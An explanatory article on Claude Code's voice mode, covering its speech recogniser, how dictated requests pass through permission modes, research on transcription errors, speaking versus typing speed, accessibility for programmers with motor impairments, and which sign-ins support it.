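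Claude Code doesn't retry after a code in the 400 range, presumably because the same request would be refused again. After any other code, it retries once if the user is still recording.

In versions 2.1.229 to 2.1.231, some copies of Claude Code didn't display the refusal. In hold mode, the line below the prompt still read "listening…", and the user learned of the failure only after the recording ended. They would then have had to repeat everything they had said. The only warning during the recording was that no dimmed words appeared in the prompt, so it helps to watch for them while speaking.

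### Who supplies the recogniser

Anthropic doesn't identify the speech recogniser in its documentation for voice mode, and reporters who covered the launch couldn't find out whether an outside company was involved. Most of the later evidence points to Deepgram, but none of it is conclusive.

The first clue came on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code by including a debugging file in a routine update. The leak contained nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Anthropic told Axios that the leak was a packaging mistake caused by human error and exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Developers copied the code and began to publish what they found in it.

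The exposed code came from the part of Claude Code that runs on the user's machine, so it could show where the program sends the audio. A speech recogniser behind Anthropic's servers would appear in that code only if an engineer had mentioned it by name, for instance in a comment or file name.

gentic.news' *Voice Mode Deep Dive* reported just such a name. By its account, the sound goes first to Anthropic and then on to Deepgram, and one of the files for voice mode has "Deepgram" in its title. The article quotes no code, however, and parts of it are hard to reconcile with the product. It describes a hands-free mode that stops after about a second and a half of silence, as well as spoken replies, and Anthropic documents neither for Claude Code. It also has Claude Code recording through Web Audio, a technology for browsers, where Anthropic describes a native module.

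*Notes from Reading Claude Code's Leaked Source*, by Aras, covers the same code but discusses voice mode only briefly and mentions no speech supplier, so it doesn't support the claim. Aras found that the voice connection requires a Claude account, which agrees with Anthropic's documentation, and that Anthropic can turn voice mode off remotely. The two sources also give different names for the connection that carries the sound. The notes are short, so Aras may have left the supplier out, but the gentic.news article is too unreliable to settle the matter alone.

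Anthropic has since confirmed that it is a Deepgram customer. Its 2026 customer story, *Deepgram ships 4–10x more durable code with Claude*, is mainly about how Deepgram's engineers use Claude Code, but it mentions in passing that Anthropic is one of Deepgram's top accounts. Deepgram's business is speech, but the story doesn't specify whether the purchase is for voice mode in Claude Code, dictation in the Claude apps, or both, and any of these could be the case.

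Anthropic's list of subprocessors, the outside companies that process personal data it handles for customers, named no supplier of speech-to-text in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' legal pages. The list had twenty names, and Deepgram was not among them. The only speech company was ElevenLabs, which provides text to speech for Claude for Work, Anthropic's business product.

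Deepgram's absence would be surprising if it received users' recordings on its own servers. It would be less surprising if Anthropic ran Deepgram's models on machines Anthropic controls, because the recordings would then never reach Deepgram. The customer story slightly supports this second possibility. According to the story, Deepgram advises its top accounts on GPUs, the chips that run such models, and customers need that advice mainly when they run the models themselves. But the story doesn't identify Anthropic as one of the accounts that get this advice.

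Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also on the list as providers of cloud infrastructure, and all three sell speech recognition, so any of them could be the supplier. Anthropic could also have trained its own speech recogniser. Deepgram is the most likely supplier on the evidence so far, but that is far from certain.

Anthropic could change which speech recogniser it uses without anyone outside the company noticing. Claude Code sends the audio to Anthropic whichever recogniser transcribes it, so a switch wouldn't require an update to the program on users' computers.

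## What happens when a spoken request is sent

Once a transcript is in the prompt, Claude Code treats it like typed text. In Anthropic's example, the developer types "refactor the auth middleware to", holds the space bar and says "use the new token validation helper". The spoken words appear at the cursor, and Claude receives a single request. Anthropic doesn't describe any marker that shows Claude which words were spoken, so Claude presumably has no reason to doubt them more than the typed ones. Developers who dictate a lot could say so in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude.

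### Sending the request

In hold mode, the text waits in the prompt until the developer presses Enter. Developers can skip that step by adding `"autoSubmit": true` to the `voice` section of the settings file, which makes releasing the key send the request. In tap mode, the second tap sends it. In either mode, Claude Code automatically sends only transcripts of at least three words. It leaves anything shorter in the prompt, so an accidental tap doesn't send a stray word.

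The three-word minimum applies to the transcript, so words already typed in the prompt presumably don't count. Someone who types a long instruction and then says "run tests" would still have to press Enter. But the minimum is low enough that saying "delete the branch" would send the prompt automatically.

Automatic sending also makes it harder to mix speech and typing. It works in the middleware example because the spoken part comes last. But a developer who speaks first and plans to type a file name afterwards would send an incomplete request when they release the key.

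Pressing Esc or Ctrl+C cancels a recording. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then discards the transcript and restores the prompt to its earlier state. The keys also work during the short time Claude Code takes to process the transcript after a recording, so people who use automatic sending can still cancel then. In the VS Code extension, if a recording reaches the silence or time limit, the transcript stays in the prompt box unsent.

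Letting go of the space bar probably didn't send the request at launch either, although Hall reported then that it did. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Voice Mode*, an unofficial guide from the time of the rollout, tells users to "release to transcribe" and to mix typed and spoken words in a single prompt, which would be hard if letting go always sent the text. Claude Almanac's *Claude Code Voice Dictation*, a summary of an early version of the official instructions, also describes mixing the two. Anyone who dictates in Claude's phone app could easily make the same assumption as Hall, because Anthropic explains that letting go of the microphone button there does send the message.

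### From the request to the changed code

When the developer presses Enter, Claude finds and edits the middleware, runs the project's tests, fixes any failures and writes a summary. Speaking the request instead of typing it affects these steps only if it changes the wording.

How often Claude Code stops to ask permission depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* and an older version of the same page, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, describe the choices. For the middleware request, the main ones work out like this:

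| Mode | Reading the files | Editing the middleware | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Goes ahead | Claude Code asks | Claude Code asks |
| Accept edits | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Claude Code asks |
| Plan | Goes ahead | Waits until the user approves a plan | A classifier decides, or Claude Code asks |
| Auto | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | A classifier decides |
| Bypass permissions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

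The classifier is a second AI model that reviews an action and either lets it run or blocks it. Users can also write rules for particular commands. A rule that allows `npm test`, for instance, lets the tests run in Manual and auto mode without a question or a review.

Manual mode was the default when voice mode came out. Auto mode followed about three weeks later as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the default in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data. So a developer with the default settings who dictates the middleware request today sees no permission prompt before Claude changes the file.

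### Which errors Claude can repair

Claude can correct a misheard word when it matches nothing in the project and only one alternative fits. For example, if the transcript reads "use the new Tolkien validation helper", a search for "Tolkien" finds nothing, but the project has a helper that validates tokens. Claude may also recover a missing word. If the transcript leaves out "new", the request could refer to an older helper, but if the project's middleware already uses the older helper, the request makes sense only for the new one.

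*Lost in Transcription* (Havare, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) collects errors from spoken questions about code. Many look repairable. For example, "async" became "a sink", "ASCII" became "ask key", and "realloc()", a C function for resizing a block of memory, became "real lock open close parentheses". A programmer would work out most of these from the rest of the sentence. In another question, about tracking `#include` dependencies in C, the recogniser transcribed the hash sign as "cache". This error is harder to spot because caching dependencies is also normal.

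The files give little help when both versions of a request make sense:

- In "do not drop the users table", the table exists whether or not the recogniser keeps the "not".
- A token could reasonably expire after fifteen minutes or after fifty.
- "Move the old tests" and "remove the old tests" are both ordinary requests, one syllable apart.
- A project may have both `session_token.py` and `session_tokens.py`, which sound nearly the same.

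Transcription is also less reliable for exact strings. If a developer dictates a new error message, nothing in the project shows whether it should read "sign in" or "sign-in". The same applies to a web address or account number that isn't in the files. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that recognition errors in telecom and retail conversations fell mainly on names, numbers, web addresses and email addresses. Some systems failed to recover even when customers spelled out their names. In hold mode, a developer can avoid many of these errors by typing the exact parts and speaking the rest.

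### What misheard words do to an agent's work

*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) measures how much different kinds of automatic speech recognition (ASR) error matter. The study used 594 requests in synthetic speech, each calling for either a single action by a software tool or no action. A small language model chose the right action 82.3% of the time with correct transcripts, and 71.9% to 74.9% of the time with transcripts from three speech recognisers, which had word error rates of 6.3% to 8.1%.

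They then took the correct transcripts of 210 requests and made one small change at a time. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, changing "the" to "a" is harmless, but changing "22" to "32" produces the wrong action. Both count as one wrong word. The table shows how far accuracy fell for each kind of change:

| What the change affected | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A negation, such as "not" | 25.7 |
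| A number | 21.9 |
| A name | 17.1 |
| A word that shows which action the user wants | 12.4 |
| Another detail of the action | 9.5 |
| A grammatical word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Any other word | 1.4 |

A second model from a different developer gave the same ranking, though the sizes of the falls differed slightly. Errors in negations were the least common kind that Wang and colleagues counted in the recognisers' own transcripts, with 42 cases compared with 128 for names. But 20 of the 42 coincided with a wrong action, compared with 37 of the 128. These transcripts often contained several errors, so the misrecognised negation or name wasn't always the cause of the wrong action.

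The failures were also hard to notice. In 103 of the 216 cases where a change turned a right action into a wrong one, the model picked the correct tool but gave it a wrong value. Only six produced output the software couldn't read. A coding agent that sets a limit of 50 instead of 15 would likewise produce working code and no error message. However, the models in this experiment were far weaker than the one in Claude Code and had no project files, so the ranking is a better guide to Claude Code than the size of each drop.

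*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to a coding agent's work. The researchers gave an agent 60 command-line tasks, first as written text and then through speech recognisers, and ran each task three times. Another model rewrote the instructions so that a person could say them aloud, with file names and paths spelled out, and a synthetic voice read them.

The agent scored 40.75% with the original text and 40.84% with speech recognised by Gemini, Google's AI model, so using speech did not measurably lower the score. With Parakeet, a dedicated speech recogniser, it scored 24.20%. Some of that drop may come from rewriting the text to be speakable, since that version scored 36.39% even as text. On 351 desktop tasks with recordings of real people, the differences were smaller. A Gemini agent scored 61.76% with text and between 55.44% and 58.87% with five recognisers.

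The choice of recogniser can therefore matter more than the choice between speaking and typing, and Anthropic has published no comparable figures for voice mode's recogniser. The command-line tasks were also unusually hard to dictate. When volunteers read them aloud, half of the recordings lasted longer than 113 seconds, and many would have hit tap mode's two-minute limit. A recogniser has far fewer chances to make a mistake in a short request such as the middleware one.

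Chiba and colleagues also tried two remedies. In the first, they gave the recogniser a list of terms from the task's files, much as Claude Code supplies the project and branch names. This made no consistent difference. In the second, a language model corrected the transcript using the same files. On the 15 tasks with the most relevant files, this raised Parakeet's score from 40.60% to 52.45%. Across 50 tasks it made almost no difference (22.64% and 22.68%), and correction lowered the score with Gemini's transcripts.

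The agent had access to the files in every case, so it evidently didn't make all the repairs by itself on those 15 tasks. Claude may do better, but it won't necessarily fix every name just because the right one is somewhere in the project. The evidence for a separate correction step is also thin, because it comes from only 15 tasks and the results varied noticeably between runs.

Havare and colleagues found a milder effect on code search. With written English questions, the right piece of code was among the first five results 92% of the time. This fell to 87% with speech recognition and was 90% after a language model corrected the transcripts. But for Tamil questions about one set of Python code, correction raised the word error rate from 46% to 56.6%.

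Even a perfect transcript differs from what the same person would have typed. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on written questions reworded to resemble speech. On Python programming problems, rambling conversational wording lowered the average score by 6.2 percentage points from 69.9%. Replacing words with others that sound like them lowered it by 0.8 points, and typing errors lowered it by at most 2.5. The largest loss, 14.4 points, came from condensing the spoken version into concise text, as some dictation programs do. Anthropic describes no such rewriting in voice mode.

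Results varied widely between models. Hu and colleagues tested small models on single questions in simulated speech rather than on an agent's work, and they caution against applying the numbers to the strongest models. Their results still suggest that a developer should check the whole spoken request, not just the words the recogniser got wrong.

### Where someone can catch the mistake

Errors are easiest to correct in the prompt, before Claude has done anything. A developer who reads "do drop the users table" there can fix it by typing one word. With automatic sending, the developer can't check the final text first. The dimmed words are still visible during the recording, but the last few may appear just as the request is sent.

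After sending the request, the developer can watch Claude work and press Esc to interrupt it. Since May 2025, according to Anthropic, users have also been able to send Claude further messages while it is busy. If the developer is dictating a correction, the first press of Esc cancels only the recording, and the developer must press Esc again to stop Claude.

In plan mode, before Claude edits anything, it studies the project and writes a plan for the developer to review. The developer can approve the plan, ask for changes, or open it in a text editor to correct a wrong name. Starting a prompt with `/plan` applies the mode to that request. In hold mode, a developer could type `/plan` and speak the rest. Plan mode suits large changes best, since reading a plan for a one-line fix may take longer than checking the fix.

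In Manual mode, the permission prompt shows the actual edit or command, so it is a good place to notice a wrong file or a `DROP TABLE` command. But the user still has to remember what they asked for, and people who approve dozens of edits a day stop reading them closely. Anthropic recommends auto mode for "reducing prompt fatigue".

Auto mode replaces most of these questions with the classifier, which is a poor check on misheard words. It checks for actions that go beyond the user's request, but its only record of that request is the transcript. Suppose a developer says "fix the tests and don't push", and the recogniser drops "don't". The classifier would block a push, which sends the changes to the shared copy of the project, if the transcript were correct. But a push matches the faulty transcript, and auto mode normally allows pushing to the project's own repository anyway. Auto mode also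 encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions, which makes it more likely to guess at an unclear phrase.

The classifier limits some of the damage. By default it blocks production deployments, forced pushes that overwrite shared history, and commands that would discard uncommitted work. A user's message can lift some of these blocks only if it names both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and a misheard word is unlikely to add both. "Do drop the users table" is an exception because it names the table. One default rule protects databases and similar resources that Claude didn't create, but only those the user hasn't named.

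Automated tests catch errors that break the program, but they rarely catch a wrong value that still works, such as a token lifetime of fifty minutes, unless someone has already written a test for the right one.

Reviewing the changes afterwards is more reliable. `git diff` shows every changed line in files that git tracks. Anthropic suggests accept edits mode for people who prefer to review this way. In that mode, Claude can also move and delete files inside the project folder without asking, so "remove the old tests" would take effect before the review. If the developer had committed the tests to git, they could restore them with one command.

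Version control can't restore a dropped database table or a file that git never tracked, and it can't stop colleagues from downloading a faulty change that Claude has already pushed.

When tap mode and auto mode are both on, a misheard word can end up in the code before anyone has read it. Reviewing the changes is then the first dependable check. Bypass permissions mode also removes the classifier, and Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated machines.

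The user can write a deny rule to block actions that should never follow from a misheard request, such as `git push`. Anthropic says that Claude Code itself enforces these rules, whatever the prompt contains. They apply in every mode, including bypass permissions.

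## Whether speaking is faster or easier than typing

Most people can say a sentence about three times as fast as they can type it. The advantage shrinks when they have to think of the sentence first, and again when they correct the transcript. For a typical request to Claude Code, speaking probably saves less than a minute, so comfort may matter more than speed.

### Measured speeds

The factor of three comes from an experiment by researchers at Stanford University, the University of Washington and the Chinese internet company Baidu. Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*, had 48 students copy short everyday phrases on an iPhone, once by speaking and once by typing on the touchscreen. The students sat in a quiet room, and Baidu's recogniser transcribed their speech. The 24 who worked in English averaged 153 words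 a minute with speech and 52 with the keyboard. The 24 who worked in Mandarin averaged 123 and 43. (Studies of this kind count every five characters of English as a word.)

The rate of 153 words a minute includes the time people spent correcting mistakes. Before corrections, it was 179. But timing began with the first sound, so the rate leaves out the second or two that many participants waited before speaking. Speech also left slightly more errors than typing in the finished English text, 0.55% against 0.35%. *Speech Recognition Versus Typing* (Kneifel, Alharbi and Stuerzlinger, 2022) also found that speech was faster on phones but typing was more accurate.

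Developers mostly use full-size keyboards. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports an online test in which 168,960 volunteers, nearly all using desktop or laptop keyboards, each copied fifteen sentences. They averaged 52 words a minute, the same as the phone typists in the Stanford and Baidu experiment, who were unusually quick. The fastest tenth typed more than about 78 words a minute and the slowest tenth less than about 26. The volunteers came from a website that offers typing tests and courses, and most were young, so programmers may well have a different average.

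Copying is a poor model of writing a request, because the words are already there. Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020), in *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription*, therefore gave 28 people three pictures at a time, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and asked for a sentence that connected them. On a later day the same people copied sentences of the same kind. The table shows the average time per sentence:

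| | Speaking | Typing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, total | 9.3 s | 16.9 s |
| Composing, total | 20.8 s | 29.2 s |
| Composing, before the first input | 11.0 s | 5.3 s |
| Composing, from first input to last | 8.2 s | 23.9 s |

(The two parts of composing by speech add up to less than the total because Foley and colleagues subtracted the recogniser's delay of 1.7 seconds from the first part.)

When composing, speakers prepared for twice as long as typists because they needed most of the sentence in mind before they started. Typists worked out more of it as they typed. Speaking still cut the total time by 29%, compared with 45% for copying. For copying, 27 of the 28 participants preferred speech. For composing, 14 preferred typing and 12 preferred speech, and the only difference in how demanding they found the two methods was that speech took less physical effort.

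Some comparisons show a much larger gap. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on the future of the keyboard in office work, cites 19 to 40 words a minute for typing original text and 125 to 175 for speech. Comparing these ranges probably exaggerates what a speaker gains, because only the typing range is likely to include pauses for thought.

### What a faster request is worth

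A 60-word request takes 24 seconds to say at 150 words a minute and 72 seconds to type at 50, so speaking saves 48 seconds. If the agent then works for ten minutes, speaking cuts the total time from 672 seconds to 624, or about 7%.

The next table replaces the round numbers with measured ones. Three rows combine the speech rate of 153 words a minute from Ruan and colleagues with typing rates from Dhakal and colleagues. The last row includes time to think, because it treats the request as five of the picture sentences, which averaged about twelve words each.

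| Rates used | Speaking | Typing | Saved | Share of total with a ten-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 24 s | 72 s | 48 s | 7.1% |
| Average typist (52 words a minute) | 24 s | 70 s | 46 s | 6.9% |
| Fast typist (78) | 24 s | 46 s | 23 s | 3.5% |
| Slow typist (26) | 24 s | 138 s | 115 s | 15.6% |
| Composing on a phone | 104 s | 146 s | 42 s | 5.6% |

In the middle three rows, the speaker and the typist were different people, and in the last row everyone used a phone. Even so, speaking saves an ordinary typist between 40 and 50 seconds whether or not thinking time is included, and it saves a slow typist far more than a fast one.

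Making corrections can cancel out the time saved by speaking. In the Stanford and Baidu experiment, corrections added only about three seconds per 60 words, but the test used everyday phrases without file names or programming terms. Foley and colleagues found that sentences with at least one correction took 25.4 seconds on average, compared with 14.7 for those without, across both methods and both tasks. If each correction took the extra 11 seconds, four or five would cancel the 48-second saving. This is a rough estimate, because longer sentences take more time anyway and are more likely to contain a mistake. Developers can also skip correcting misheard words that Claude will obviously understand.

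Speaking saves less time on short requests. Anthropic's eleven-word middleware example takes about 4 seconds to say and 13 to type at the average rates, and one correction takes up the time saved.

A developer who does other work during the ten-minute wait, or who keeps several Claude Code sessions busy at once, cares about the time spent writing requests, so the wait is the wrong comparison for them. Speaking fifty 60-word requests a day instead of typing them would save forty minutes, before subtracting time for corrections, though few people probably write that much.

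### Why programming by voice used to be hard

Dictation was once far slower than typing. Ruan and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people using speech composed text at 7.8 words a minute and copied it at 13.6, compared with 32.5 with a keyboard and mouse. People who tried to fix a mistake by voice often made things worse, because the recogniser could get the correction wrong too.

Code added difficulties of its own. Take a line that sets a price to zero:

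`totalPrice = 0;`

To dictate `totalPrice = 0;`, a programmer has to convey the symbols and the capital letter as well as the words. In one research system, the commands would be roughly "type camel total price", "symbol equal", "type zero", "symbol semicolon", where "camel" means joining the words and capitalizing the second. The programmer also needs commands to move the cursor, select lines and undo mistakes.

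Many people who built voice programming systems did so because their hands hurt. *Exploring Motor-impaired Programmers' Use of Speech Recognition* (Nowrin, Ordóñez and Vertanen, 2022) describes several cases. Tavis Rudd, a developer with repetitive strain injury (RSI), pain caused by repeated movements, built a spoken version of the Python language with more than 1,000 commands. Ryan Hileman left a software job because of severe hand pain and began work on Talon, a free program that lets people control a computer with speech and eye movements. Serenade, another voice programming tool, began after one of its founders developed RSI.

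These systems required the exact command. A short, unusual word is quick to say and hard to confuse with anything else, so Talon users say "slap" to put a semicolon at the end of a line and "drip" for a comma. But the vocabulary takes weeks or months to learn.

Nowrin and Vertanen (2023), in *Programming by Voice*, asked programmers to say lines of code aloud and found that a commercial recogniser made many errors. Adapting it with transcripts of spoken code cut the error rate by 27% in relative terms. Novices tended to read out the syntax, whereas experts spoke more naturally, and a system with a fixed set of commands can't easily allow for both. Havare and colleagues report that recognisers still frequently drop the underscores in names.

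GitHub's Copilot Voice, which *LipCoder* (2026) cites alongside Serenade, let developers describe the code they wanted in ordinary language, but they also used spoken commands to move around the editor. GitHub offered the tool only as a preview.

With a coding agent, the developer can say "start the total at zero and add the price of each item in the basket". Claude supplies the punctuation and most of the names, so the developer no longer needs the command vocabulary for that part of the work. They still have to read the result, scroll through files and sometimes change a line by hand.

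### Programmers with pain or motor impairments

People who find typing painful or impossible have the most to gain. In 2022, Nowrin and colleagues interviewed seven programmers with motor impairments, including spinal muscular atrophy, nerve damage and temporary RSI. All seven combined voice with a keyboard and mouse. They described learning the voice commands as frustrating and stressful, and five wished they could program in natural language. One imagined that a better system would feel like pair programming, in which two people work on the same code together. That is a fair description of how people now use coding agents. Six of the seven expected variable names to be a particular problem.

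Creed and Sarcar also interviewed seven developers, all with RSI or chronic pain, for *Voice Coding Experiences for Developers with Physical Impairments*. Six used Talon. One developer thought a year's practice was enough to match someone using a keyboard and mouse, and another already coded faster by voice than they ever had by hand. Both had at least 20 years' programming experience, so a beginner might not do as well.

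Five of the seven then tried a prototype with plainer commands, such as "select lines 24 to 28". Not all of them welcomed the ordinary words, and the feedback showed a need for distinct one-syllable commands and a way to chain them. The earlier interviews had instead shown a wish for natural language, but both preferences make sense for different tasks. Someone who knows exactly which character to change will find "slap" quicker than explaining the change to an agent and waiting for it, while someone who wants a new feature would much rather describe it.

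An agent and a voice command system can complement each other. dotat.at's *What Does a Coder Do If They Can't Type?* is a first-hand account by a programmer who can't type or write by hand because of chronic pain, and who took months to learn to work without either. Their set-up is built around Talon, a voice command system. A programmer in that position could use Claude Code for most of the writing and Talon for small edits. They would need something like Talon anyway to press the key that starts voice mode.

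Both groups of interviewees were small and included only people who had kept programming by voice. Those who gave up, or left the profession, might describe it differently. The interviews were also about tools that put the developer's own code on the screen, so they show what these programmers wanted but not whether Claude Code provides it.

### Spoken requests to coding assistants

No one appears to have published a controlled comparison of speaking and typing in Claude Code. The evidence on voice mode itself is individual accounts, such as Abyzov's, and the rest of the evidence comes from other tools.

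The closest experiment took place in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland in 2025. Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues (2026), in *Say What?*, analysed the work of 919 students who described small tasks in their own words so that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, could write the code. Students could type or speak. As in hold mode, the transcript appeared in a box, and they could edit it before sending. The table shows how often the first request produced working code:

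| Task | Typed | Spoken, unedited | Spoken, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the negative numbers in a list | 52% | 35% | 38% |
| Add up the even numbers | 58% | 38% | 50% |
| Find the position of the last zero | 36% | 31% | 26% |

Unedited speech did significantly worse than typing on the first two tasks. Edited speech didn't differ significantly from typing on any task, and Riegel and colleagues suggest that students who edit may do as well as those who type. The table supports this only weakly, because editing barely helped on the first task and few students did it. Between 26 and 35 students edited a spoken request on each task, compared with about 830 who typed, so even a large difference could fail to be statistically significant.

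Students also chose their own method, and 813 of the 919 only ever typed. The few who spoke may have differed from the rest in ability, confidence or accent; seventeen students mentioned being non-native speakers as a reason to type. The recogniser was not configured for programming terms, whereas Anthropic tunes voice mode for them. Almost everyone eventually succeeded, including 48 of the 51 students whose first request on the first task was unedited speech. Similarly, a bad first request to Claude Code often adds one more round rather than causing the task to fail.

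Jacobs and Kiesler (2025), in *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education*, studied ninth-grade pupils who talked to an AI programming tutor that answered aloud. According to Riegel and colleagues' summary, the pupils mostly wanted help with debugging and thought the tutor competent, although about 30% of its feedback was wrong. They had particular trouble putting code into words, which sometimes led to nonsensical replies. Beginners may find describing code aloud much harder than professionals do.

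### The dispute over long dictation

Some developers talk for a minute or two and send the transcript unedited. The argument for this is that people leave things out when typing is a chore. A speaker is more likely to give the coding agent useful details, such as why the change is needed, what has already failed and which parts of the project to leave alone.

Some evidence suggests that people say more than they type. The unedited spoken requests in Auckland were 7% to 21% longer than the typed ones, depending on the task. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a comparison of spoken and typed interviews with an AI interviewer, found that typed answers got steadily shorter after about the tenth exchange, and shrank much more than spoken ones. A long session with a coding agent can run past ten exchanges. One student in Auckland reported thinking harder about what the code had to do when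 describing it aloud.

Longer requests don't necessarily contain more information, though. When Hu and colleagues rewrote test questions in a conversational style, the questions grew from 41 words to 69, but the added words were hesitation, repetition and false starts rather than new facts.

One argument for typing is that writing forces people to work out what they want. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist cited by both Ruan and colleagues and Foley and colleagues, has argued that speaking draws on the same mental resources as solving problems, so it is hard to do both at once. The long pauses before people spoke in the picture experiment are consistent with this, as are many of the comments from Auckland. One student, who found it easier to think while typing and go back to fix earlier parts, wrote, "I am not bottlenecked by my typing speed, but rather, my thought speed." In the 250 comments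 that the researchers analysed closely, remarks on how typing affected planning were favourable 44 times and unfavourable once, while remarks on voice were favourable 6 times and unfavourable 17 times. However, most students had never tried voice for these tasks, so many of those remarks describe what they expected.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* proposes a compromise in which people speak to get ideas out and type to revise them. A request to a coding agent often needs both, which hold mode allows.

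Hu and colleagues' results suggest that organisation matters more than polish. On Python problems, wording in the style of a prepared talk lowered the models' scores by only 1.5 points, compared with 6.2 for rambling speech. Deleting the "ums" from the rambling version didn't help. When the researchers let one small model reason at length before answering arithmetic questions, it handled nearly all the typing errors but did hardly any better with conversational wording.

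By that measure, spending ten seconds deciding what to say would improve a request more than cleaning up the transcript afterwards. But the questions in these tests already contained everything the model needed, so rambling could only make the results worse. The tests can't show what happens when a developer remembers an important constraint halfway through a ramble. So long dictation seems most useful early in a task, when the developer is still explaining the problem, and least useful for a precise change that takes one sentence to type.

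### Noise, other people and the voice

The speed experiments took place in quiet rooms, with participants who had no other task, but speech is less suited to offices. After an hour of talking to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Clement Levallois wrote on the blog nocodefunctions that speaking was ideal for working from home but not practical in a shared office. Creed and Sarcar interviewed developers who reported similar trouble in cafés and during remote pair programming, where background noise led to misheard commands.

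Speaking commands is also a problem during calls. One developer didn't like to interrupt a team conversation by telling Talon to "wake up", and another confused colleagues on Zoom with a stream of strange commands. Voice mode should cause fewer accidental recordings because it records only after a key press, but people nearby still hear the request, which may rule it out for confidential work. Some programmers Nowrin and colleagues interviewed worried about being overheard, and others worried about sending speech to a cloud service.

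Embarrassment can put people off using voice. Participants in Foley and colleagues' experiment called talking to a phone in public awkward, and a few felt uncomfortable even in a private room with only the experimenter present. Students in Auckland made 20 negative remarks about using voice where they were sitting and 18 about equipment, such as a laptop without a microphone.

Speaking all day can also strain the voice. Two of Creed and Sarcar's interviewees warned of "voice RSI", which mainly affects people new to voice control, and recommended regular breaks and commands of one or two syllables. Requests to a coding agent are much longer than that, but there are far fewer of them. Fifty 60-word requests take about twenty minutes to say, spread over a day, which is probably easier on the throat than dictating every line of code. Someone who switches to voice because of sore hands should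 still build up gradually, and can type the shorter requests if their hands allow it.

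## Who can use voice mode and where the audio goes

Anyone who signs in to Claude Code with a Claude.ai account can now use voice mode, unless their organisation has turned it off. The audio goes to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic has published detailed rules on how long it keeps the transcripts and whether it trains models on them, but has said much less about the recordings.

### From 5% of users to general access

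Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced when the 5% limit ended. In March it planned a broader release within weeks, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic rolls out voice mode for Claude Code to developers* (2026). Anthropic's release notes from 5 March to 18 April list around thirty changes to voice mode, but none that opens it to more people. Anthropic could have used a feature flag to give more users access, so the change needn't have appeared in the notes.

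Anthropic had almost certainly stopped holding some users back by September 2026, and probably months earlier if the release went to plan. By September, its documentation listed only three requirements: a Claude.ai account, a local microphone and, for people who run Claude Code in WSL, the WSLg add-on. The current instructions give only one reason why Claude Code might not recognise the `/voice` command, which is the wrong kind of sign-in. If Anthropic were still limiting access to some users, that would be an obvious second reason to list.

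Some people with access to voice mode had trouble using it. Until 13 March, some people with a new installation had to run `/voice` twice to activate it. On Windows, voice mode failed until 14 March for people who had installed Claude Code through npm, a tool for distributing JavaScript programs. It also failed until 17 March for people using Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2). People using WSL on Windows 10 got only a clearer error message that day, but according to the current documentation, they can use voice mode if they install WSL from the Microsoft Store.

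The VS Code extension had dictation by 28 April, when Anthropic changed it to follow the user's language setting, according to that day's release notes. The notes up to 18 April don't mention dictation being added to the extension, so the exact date is unclear.

Anthropic released agent view, the screen for managing several sessions at once, as a research preview on 11 May. Developers open it with `claude agents` and can start a bug fix or a code review from there, according to Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026). By September they could also dictate into it in hold mode or tap mode. The current documentation lists only hold mode for agent view, so Anthropic has either dropped tap mode there or corrected a mistake.

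### Which sign-ins work

Most individuals use Claude Code with the same Claude.ai account as the chat product, and a monthly subscription covers their use up to a limit. Voice mode works only with this kind of sign-in. Four other routes, which companies use more often, don't support it:

- **An API key** is a secret code that a program sends with each request so that Anthropic can charge the right customer. The customer pays for the amount of text processed, which suits automated jobs and companies that want to track each team's spending.
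- **Amazon Bedrock** lets customers use Claude and other AI models through their Amazon cloud account.
- **Google Cloud's Agent Platform**, called Vertex AI in Anthropic's older documentation, does the same for Google's cloud customers.
- **Microsoft Foundry** is Microsoft's equivalent.

A company that already rents its servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can add Claude to the same bill and control access with the same tools. It may also avoid the months a large firm can take to approve a new supplier. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, customers on Bedrock and Google Cloud can manage the keys that encrypt their stored data, and on all three cloud services, Claude Code doesn't send Anthropic usage statistics or error reports by default.

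Anthropic doesn't explain why these customers can't use voice mode. Some companies may have chosen Bedrock or Google Cloud to keep their data with their cloud provider, and dictation would send their recordings to Anthropic. That could be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why voice mode is also unavailable with an API key or through Foundry, where requests already go to Anthropic's own infrastructure. The speech service may not accept the sign-in methods these customers use.

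Subscribers can also lose voice mode by accident. If a developer has stored an API key in the variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` for another project, Claude Code uses that key instead of the Claude.ai sign-in. Since 26 March, Claude Code has hidden commands that the current sign-in doesn't support, so `/voice` disappears from the menu and typing it produces "Unknown command". To get voice mode back, the developer has to remove the key and restart Claude Code.

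### Price and plans

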